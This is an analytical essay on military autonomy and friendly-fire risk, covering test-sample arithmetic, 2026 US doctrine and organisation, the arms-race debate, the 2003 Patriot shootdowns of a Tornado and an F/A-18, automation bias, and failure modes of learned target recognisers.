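One video of a drone swarm may be enough to make a defence ministry fear a rival's speed, whether or not the swarm works. It is much harder for a force to establish its own error rate, because the errors that matter are rare. If a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft that pass it, a trial with 1,000 passes has a 37% chance of showing no errors. To be 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 passes without a mistake.

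Programmes under pressure often run far fewer tests than planned. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but ran only 33. The US Government Accountability Office blamed schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused an Osprey crash that killed 19 people.

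If the testers of an automatic battery ran the same share of their 3,000 passes, they would complete about 960. Even without a single error, they could rule out only an error rate above one in 320. Suppose that 1,000 friendly flights pass the battery for every fight. An error-free full trial would show that friendly fire destroys at most about one aircraft per fight, which justifies fast mode. The shortened trial would leave open a loss of up to about 3, which is over the limit of 2.6, so the commander would not know whether fast mode saved more aircraft than it lost.

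The V-22 is better evidence that deadlines shorten tests than that foreign rivals do, because its programme manager blamed a funding deadline and no enemy was about to field a tiltrotor. Scharre argues that a supposed race adds another deadline in organisations that already have accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly a third of all who died in that period.

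Even against a fast rival, rushing a fast weapon into use is harder to justify than using one. Suppose another year of tests would reduce friendly fire from 2 aircraft per fight to 1. During that year, a side that waits in slow mode loses 7.6 aircraft per fight, compared with 7 if it fields the untested weapon. Waiting therefore loses 0.6 more aircraft per fight that year, but saves one in every fight afterwards. Skipping the tests reduces total losses only if the side expects more than about 1.7 times as many fights in that year as in all the years that follow. An army already at war may well expect that, but an army at peace that is preparing for a possible war usually has no reason to.

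Legislators have also pushed in the opposite direction. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a mandatory review process for autonomous weapons into its defence bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The House committee's version included a programme for reporting AI incidents. Neither had become law at that point.

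### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at, contains the clearest official statement of the table's logic. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished that June. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

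The same chapter describes a change from current practice, in which a person starts each action, to systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it. In the terms used here, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

They also warned that forces must not rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, that AI-assisted decisions raise serious moral and legal problems that require clear ethical guidelines, and that commanders remain responsible for what their forces attack. The document does not include such guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was presumably talking about newer AI software,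 since Phalanx has selected and attacked targets in its automatic mode for decades.

The sentence about complete autonomy is conditional and does not commit anyone to buy or use such a weapon. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from several years of work, including exercises and wargames. The sentence matters for the arms race because its stated reason is what rivals may do. A Chinese or Russian planner who reads the leaked wording has grounds to raise their estimate of p, even if no American weapon has changed.

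### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

American plans for organisation and funding show a somewhat different kind of competition. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*, writes that the command is meant to help all the services adopt autonomous and robotic equipment quickly. A team called Project Agincourt is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027 and to try out a way of buying weapons that brings frontline operators together with engineers and entrepreneurs.

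Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins wars and that a military needs a system built to adapt. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he also complained that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it. Like his call earlier that year to accelerate, the announcement is good evidence of a race to adopt new weapons, but only indirect evidence of a race to remove people from the decision to fire.

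The command may also never exist in the form Hegseth described. In October, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as still a concept in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The president can set up a command on his own authority if he notifies Congress, but the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. The Senate committee's bill would allow such a command but not require one. A Pentagon memo published on 3 December set early January as the target for plans to name a commander, but a Defense Daily headline, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, described support in the annual defence bill as tenuous.

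A lack of money could also hold the command back, according to Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026). The administration wanted $350 billion of its defence spending to come through a reconciliation bill, a budget measure the Senate can pass by simple majority. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has said a defence bill of that size "is not going to happen". In Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*, he suggests that one with around $100 billion for defence might pass.

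### What is known about Russia and China

Evidence about Russian weapons comes partly from drones used in combat. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a 2023 report by the Institute for Science and International Security on the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last phase of flight. The computer does not by itself make the Lancet an autonomous weapon, because the software may only keep the drone on a target that its operator picked. The V2U may be more autonomous, but reports that it is fully autonomous have not been confirmed.

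China's armed forces have fought no major war since 1979, so there is no comparable combat record of how they would use such weapons. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Scharre notes that American writers call this "hyperwar". Both terms describe what theorists expect, which may differ from what either military has decided to do.

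China's role in other countries' drones is easier to trace. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and they say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons. Chinese engineers can therefore learn from the war in Ukraine even though China isn't fighting in it. But this evidence doesn't establish whether a Chinese destroyer or drone swarm would wait for a person's approval before attacking. American planners who assume it would not are guessing, and Chinese planners have to guess about American forces too.

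### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

In Ukraine, lost radio links have driven the move towards autonomy at least as much as speed has. Early in the full-scale war, small attack drones depended on a pilot who watched the drone's video and steered it by radio. Both armies learned to jam the signal. Jamming works best close to the target, where the drone is near the enemy's transmitters and far from its pilot, so a drone often lost its link in the last seconds before impact.

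Developers responded to jamming by changing radio frequencies and by building drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and which a radio jammer cannot block. They also added software that keeps the drone on course to a target the pilot marked before the link failed. The next step is software that looks for a target itself after the link fails, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

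An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a pilot hits the target in 60% of attacks when the link holds, and onboard software hits it in 40%, with or without a link. If jamming cuts the link in three attacks out of four, the pilot's rate falls to 15%, and the software hits nearly three times as often. The software becomes the better choice once jamming breaks more than a third of the links, even though it is no faster than the pilot and is less accurate when the link holds.

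The usual remedies for excessive speed do not work for a drone without a communications link. Earlier detection of threats gives the operator of a fast missile battery more time, but the operator of an unlinked drone cannot veto its attack however slowly it flies, because there is no way to reach it. Connecting the drone by optical fibre is the better remedy, since it keeps a person in control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

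In 2017, Altmann and Sauer foresaw two motives for building weapons that work without a radio link. Such weapons are harder to disrupt or hijack, and they avoid the delay between command and response, which Altmann and Sauer thought was much more important. For small drones in Ukraine, however, resistance to jamming seems to have been the stronger motive so far. This creates a security dilemma, because an army that jams drones to protect its soldiers gives its enemy a reason to build drones that need no pilot.

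Speed still matters elsewhere in the same war. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian official cited by Kempkey and colleagues. People have to keep up with an average of one target every 50 seconds. But autonomous attacks remained the exception. Scharre told Rodriguez in late 2025 that the drones at the front were mostly remote-controlled and did not really cooperate with each other, and Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

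### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Altmann and Sauer predicted that autonomous weapons were "bound to foment an arms race". They expected speed to decide future combat and the technology to spread easily. Autonomous weapons need sensors and software that civilian companies are already making cheaper, whereas nuclear weapons need ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. They cited lidar, the laser sensor in self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They also expected each side to watch the other's progress, fill the gaps with speculation and speed up its own development before diplomats could agree on a ban.

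The spread of cheap drones since 2017 supports the technological part of the argument. Some of its military examples have held up less well. One was the X-47B, an experimental American drone that landed on an aircraft carrier by itself, cited as a sign of what was coming. Although such a demonstration can alarm rivals, the US Navy never fielded the X-47B as a combat aircraft, and the programme that followed it produced a refuelling tanker.

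Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires rivals to drive each other to increase military spending at abnormal rates. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Bloomberg Government had estimated US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In 2025 Scharre still put AI at roughly 1% of the budget.

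Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, reports that the Pentagon's 2027 US budget request includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received $226 million. All the drone and counter-drone items in the request total nearly $74 billion, about 5% of the $1.5 trillion that, according to Defense Daily, President Trump requested for defence as a whole.

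Even these sums do not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. Congress may not approve them, they include remote-controlled drones and defences against drones, and the definition requires a second country whose total military spending is also growing abnormally because of the rivalry. But they weaken Scharre's argument that the amounts are far too small to raise the question of an arms race. A comparable Chinese figure would help more than further detail about the American one, but spending on software is hard to separate from the rest of a defence budget, even in countries that publish one.

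Altmann and Sauer also count qualitative races, in which rivals compete for better technology instead of more weapons, so low spending would not refute them. Scharre accepts something similar, using biology's idea of a race in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other. He warns of an "arms race in speed" that leaves neither side ahead. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's institute for disarmament research, likewise called the military competition in AI primarily one for speed, above all for less time between detecting a target and firing (UA.News, *UNIDIR Director Geiss warns of approaching machine warfare*).

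Scharre worries that believing in a race is itself a reason to shorten tests, so officials who tell their engineers that a race is on may produce the unsafe weapons that critics of the race fear. In the earlier example, talk of a race also raises each side's estimate of p. A government can, and probably should, worry about a rival's speed without announcing that it is in a race.

### Whether the competition makes war more likely

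Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to start an arms race and make crises less stable, and they argued that each effect feeds the other. In their Cold War examples, the arms race produced missiles that carried several warheads, and these increased the fear of a first strike. Fear of a first strike also gave each side a reason to put its weapons on more kinds of carrier, such as nuclear submarines.

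Kempkey and colleagues are more cautious. They studied whether smaller wars, such as the one in Ukraine, raise the risk of a war between great powers, including through the testing of AI weapons in combat. They think smaller wars almost certainly speed up the development and spread of such weapons. They call a resulting increase in the risk of a great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They assess only the risk that smaller wars add, and they don't put a number on it.

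Arms races between states that were already rivals have been associated with a markedly higher chance of war, and the United States and China are rivals. Weapons that leave less time for decisions can also turn a crisis into a war by accident. But many arms races have ended without war, and much of today's military spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway.

If fast autonomous weapons favour the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. So far, the war in Ukraine suggests that they favour the defender. Scharre observed that drones overhead make it almost impossible to gather troops for an assault unseen, which has helped to keep the front lines still. That may change if swarms become able to break through defences. A rival that sees swarm software being developed cannot easily tell whether it is meant for attack or defence.

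## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the problem of rare enemies

The calculations so far have used invented rates of friendly fire, but the US Army's Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq provide some real ones. Within 11 days they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

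The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, counted up to 40 American Patriot batteries in the campaign and 22 from four allied countries. They were there to stop ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then fall towards the target along an arc. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The batteries had no orders to shoot at aircraft, and the crews that fired did not think they were shooting at aircraft. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

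Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen instantly.

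The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that a fighter descending to land could meet them. A senior Royal Air Force source told FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could have met them.

A working IFF set would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's set before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. The inquiry concluded that the set most likely lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but nobody had loaded its codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. If the whole set had lost power, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either, but the inquiry still counted the missing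 codes as a contributory factor.

The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with the wider picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

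According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, put the time available at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because its members had the flight recorder, the wreckage and the witness statements. A minute would have let the crew wait 20 seconds for the flight path to change, but if they had less than 10 seconds and the missile was real, waiting would have meant being hit.

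US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Patriot crews had been watching for Iraqi missiles of the same type.

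Several other aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop strips of foil to confuse the radar, and call a radar-control aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock, according to a history by Lambeth quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. These cases don't appear in any count of shootdowns, but they took aircrews' attention away from the enemy. In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

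### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until a launcher went back to "ready". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) thinks commanders wanted a second look before any missile was fired.

On 2 April, White and another pilot were near Karbala, flying back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the air-defence command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile too and judged that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made all the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

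The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds.

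The published accounts disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command's summary indicates that both batteries misidentified White's aircraft as a missile, but does not explain how a jet could be mistaken for something so much faster. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. In his account, there was no missile, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, it found White's aircraft nearby.

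The accounts also disagree about whether anyone approved the shot. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order the launch. His version fits better with Central Command's finding, reported by NBC News, that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status.

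If Hawley is right about interference, the agreement between the batteries may have been very weak evidence of a missile. Two independent radars that each mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights would both do so on the same flight only once in 100 million. If one source of interference affects both radars, the second report adds almost no evidence, yet the crews will feel as confident as if the reports were independent.

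An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. Central Command said in December 2004 that it planned no disciplinary action.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused any damage. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today, for its article *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where the computer predicted those missiles would land.

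In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so a pilot deciding whether to fly faced a risk of about one in 20,500 per sortie. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often such a target turns out to be friendly. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. By that count, 18% of the engagements hit a friendly aircraft.

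The 18% is based on two events, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen in another war. If engagements were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The gap between the two percentages comes from the low base rate of enemy missiles. Let F be the number of friendly sorties and E the number of enemy missiles. Let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that a sortie triggers an alarm, and d the chance that a missile does. Then

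friendly share of alarms = F·f / (F·f + E·d)

If the software raised a false alarm on only one sortie in 10,000 and detected 99% of missiles, the 41,000 sorties would produce 4.1 false alarms and the nine missiles would produce 8.9 real ones. About 32% of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. Cutting that share to 1% without missing more missiles would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 456,000 sorties. Few testers could demonstrate such a rate, since the whole air campaign had less than a tenth that many sorties.

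The base rate can also vary by type of target. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The only one of the 11 engagements against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit a friendly aircraft, the Tornado. A crew that knew how rare such missiles were in this war would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on its screen, but the inquiry found that training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

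A rate per sortie also doesn't show how many times the software has to classify an aircraft correctly. If every sortie passed each of some 60 batteries once, the batteries would make about 2.5 million observations, which agrees with the Board's estimate of "in the millions". Two errors would then be a rate of one in 1.2 million observations. To hold false alarms to one in 10,000 sorties, the software could misclassify a friendly aircraft no more than once in 600,000 observations.

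However, these observations are not independent. An aircraft whose IFF has failed cannot answer any of the batteries it passes, so the danger is concentrated in a few flights. Suppose IFF fails on one sortie in 100, and one in 100 of those aircraft flies a path that meets the missile criteria. There would then be a false alarm on one sortie in 10,000. If IFF failed on one sortie in 10 instead, the campaign would produce 41 false alarms with the same classification software.

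The Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in Iraq. Training exercises had shown the same weakness before the war, and the Board's members said they were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software calls something a missile. Some real missiles would then fail the test.

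A simple model shows roughly how many. Suppose the software scores each track on how closely it resembles a missile and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The scores of friendly aircraft form a bell curve, and those of missiles form another of the same width, centered higher on the scale. The curves are spaced so that one threshold gives the example's rates of one false alarm in 10,000 sorties and 99% detection. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, again with 41,000 sorties and nine missiles.

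| False-alarm rate per sortie | Friendly alarms | Missiles missed | Friendly share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 0.01 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.5% |

If every alarm leads to a shot that hits, tightening the threshold from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 saves 3.7 aircraft and lets through an extra 0.25 of a missile. That is worthwhile unless a missile hit is more than about 15 times as bad as losing an aircraft. Tightening it again, to one in a million, saves 0.37 aircraft and lets through an extra 0.55 of a missile, which is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is at least one and a half times as bad as a missile hit. In 2003 the coalition worried about missiles with chemical warheads, and a hit from one could be far worse than losing an aircraft.

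Real scores probably do not follow bell curves. A failed IFF set or a burst of interference can make a friendly track look very much like a missile, and a stricter threshold would prevent few of these errors.

Gathering more evidence usually works better than setting a stricter threshold. Suppose a second, independent check correctly clears nine in ten of the friendly aircraft that trigger an alarm and wrongly clears one missile in 1,000. Alarms caused by friendly aircraft fall from 4.1 to 0.41, as with the stricter threshold, but missed missiles rise only from 0.09 to about 0.1. A data link to headquarters might provide such a check, as might waiting 20 seconds when the crew has time. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link of its own, and its crew fired without waiting.

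### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how such accidents had become almost inevitable in his branch. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

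The team traced the problem to decisions made many years earlier. Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft. Its engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much easier to make. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for people to control each step. The Army concluded that Patriot had done very well, though outside scientists soon disputed that.

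Later upgrades automated more of the work, and operators who had once controlled engagements gradually became supervisors of a process that ran mostly without them. The Army did not change its training, procedures or staffing to suit the new role.

Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the faults, and crews were not warned about them in training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

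According to Hawley, the prevailing culture among Patriot crews was one of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills that crews could pass by following a routine, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. This led to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

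Hawley had a personal stake in the question, since he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode, and events in 2003 proved him right. His team also worked backwards from two known accidents, so it could easily find causes that were present in many units that shot down nobody. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both reported that crews learned to trust the system. Hawley also criticized his own profession in his 2007 report, because its specialists had assessed Patriot for 20 years without raising the alarm. The evidence that crews trusted the computer too much is therefore strong. It is less clear that the accidents were almost inevitable, since a working IFF set would have saved the Tornado.

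*Machine Failing* (2024) blames the shootdowns on a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and rejects the idea that a better Army culture could have prevented them. The overly broad missile criteria support this view, because training cannot change what the software classifies as a missile. But a crew in the habit of doubting the screen might have waited during the minute it had to decide, which the inquiry thought would probably have saved the Tornado.

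How an organisation uses a machine also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It finds that organisations can use the same technology differently through their doctrine, training and certification, but that accidents remain possible even where they try to counter automation bias.

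### Whether automatic mode was the right choice

The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that many ballistic missiles arriving at once would overwhelm people.

The arithmetic also supports their view. If 900 missiles had arrived during the same 41,000 sorties, the software in the example would have raised 891 real alarms and the same 4.1 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been for a friendly aircraft. The stricter threshold, which looked worthwhile against nine missiles, would have let another 25 missiles through to save 3.7 aircraft. A heavy attack does not reduce the number of friendly aircraft at risk, but the software protects the coalition from far more missiles.

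Nobody could be sure before the war that so few missiles would come. But the coalition knew how many sorties it planned to fly, and after the first days it could see how light the missile attack was. By 2 April, two weeks into the war, commanders had already responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. However, they left the computers in automatic mode, so an order to ready the launchers caused the system to fire.

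Automatic mode could have prevented more harm than it caused, even in this war. Assuming that a missile hit is as bad as the loss of an aircraft and that slower firing would have spared both aircraft, automatic mode was the better choice if slower firing would have let through more than two of the nine missiles. No published study estimates how many would have got through, but ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond that the number could well have been higher than two.

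The defence fits the Tornado less well. The Patriot crew faced one supposed missile, had about a minute to decide, and launched the interceptor themselves. Brookings suggests that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough on their own to cause this accident, but the inquiry's finding about the IFF set contradicts that. The coalition could also have kept automatic firing for ballistic missiles and told crews to check apparent anti-radiation missiles more carefully, at least while Iraq was firing none.

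### What changed afterwards

The quickest response came from the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries. After the second shootdown, it barred crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order acted as an extremely strict threshold for firing, and it did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force's permission was still required when Hawley wrote in 2017.

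The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving aircraft safe corridors for their return flights, sharing more data between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control over their batteries. Hawley's team wanted soldiers to make the firing decisions in practice as well as on paper, which would take much more expertise than the crews had. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF planned to fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a newer IFF system by mid-2007.

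The Army rewrote the software. It also tried out a larger command post because it believed two people in a van were no longer enough to run an engagement. During tests of the new version in 2006, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

By 2017 he saw some progress. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, had added oversight to the firing decision, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the planned scenario.

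According to Brookings, the Army's later manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The rule protects a friendly aircraft only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. It would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18 in 2003, because the software classified both as missiles.

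## How learned target recognition goes wrong

Patriot's engineers wrote down criteria for what should count as a missile, such as its speed and course, so the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. Nobody can write a similar rule for a tank seen through a drone's camera, because the tank may face any direction, be half hidden by trees or be covered in mud. Developers instead train a recogniser, a program that derives its criteria from examples.

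Developers start with images that people have labelled with categories such as "tank", "truck" or "no target". A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The recogniser multiplies and adds these numbers using millions of adjustable values, called weights, to produce a raw score for each category. When the scores do not match the label, the training software shifts the weights slightly to raise the right category's score. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says that developers typically use thousands of images to train such weapons on broad categories like "military truck" or "person".

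Many recognisers then turn the raw scores into percentages with this formula:

share of a category = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

Suppose an image gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for no target. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "tank" gets 54.6/64.7, or 84%.

The weapon attacks if the percentage exceeds a threshold that people have set. If p is the chance that the object really is a tank, v the value of destroying a tank and c the cost of attacking something else, an attack is worthwhile when p·v > (1 − p)·c, which means

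p > c/(v + c)

If a wrong attack does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 80%, so the object scored at 84% becomes a target. (The law separately limits harm to civilians, whatever this ratio is.) The calculation works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 84% of objects scored at 84% really are tanks.

A learned criterion is harder to inspect than a written one. Engineers can read the list of categories, but they usually cannot tell from the weights which features of an image produced a score. To correct an error, they add examples and retrain the recogniser, which may change the scores of objects it used to get right.

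### Unfamiliar conditions

A recogniser works best on images like those it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between those images and the conditions in which the weapon operates, such as snow, smoke, a new camera or a new model of truck. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argued that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and check autonomous systems.

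An average test score can hide poor accuracy in some conditions. Suppose nine out of ten test images show summer and the rest show snow. A recogniser that is right 95% of the time in summer scores 91.5% overall, even if it is right only 60% of the time in snow, which is the accuracy an army would get when using it in a snowy winter.

The US Air Force ran into this problem in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program did well under ideal conditions, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile that a sensor viewed at an angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time.

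Simpson blamed the training data. Suitable data are hard to get because few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side, whereas carmakers can photograph as many pedestrians as they like. Developers therefore add synthetic images, which they generate from real ones.

His account is nearly five years old and leaves out details such as the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. The account shows that a large drop can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens with recognisers built in 2026.

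Developers now have far more combat footage. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine, shot in varied weather and terrain, to its training library, according to a DefenseScoop report relayed by the Ukrainian article *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026). That should help in Ukraine, but it will help less in a desert, at sea or against an army with different vehicles.

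Even with better images, a recogniser can mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones when both sides use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other. If the training labels treat every T-72 as an enemy, a recogniser that identifies T-72s perfectly will also attack its own army's T-72s. Armies paint marks on their vehicles, but mud can cover a mark and the enemy can copy it. A commander can confine the drone to ground that only the enemy holds, but if friendly tanks advance into that area after launch, no one can warn a drone that has no radio link.

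### High scores for wrong answers

A commander could accept a recogniser that was often wrong in snow if its confidence scores also fell in snow, because the weapon would then attack less often. In the Air Force test, the scores stayed high. Simpson said the program was confident that it was right 90% of the time, and that this worried him more than its low accuracy.

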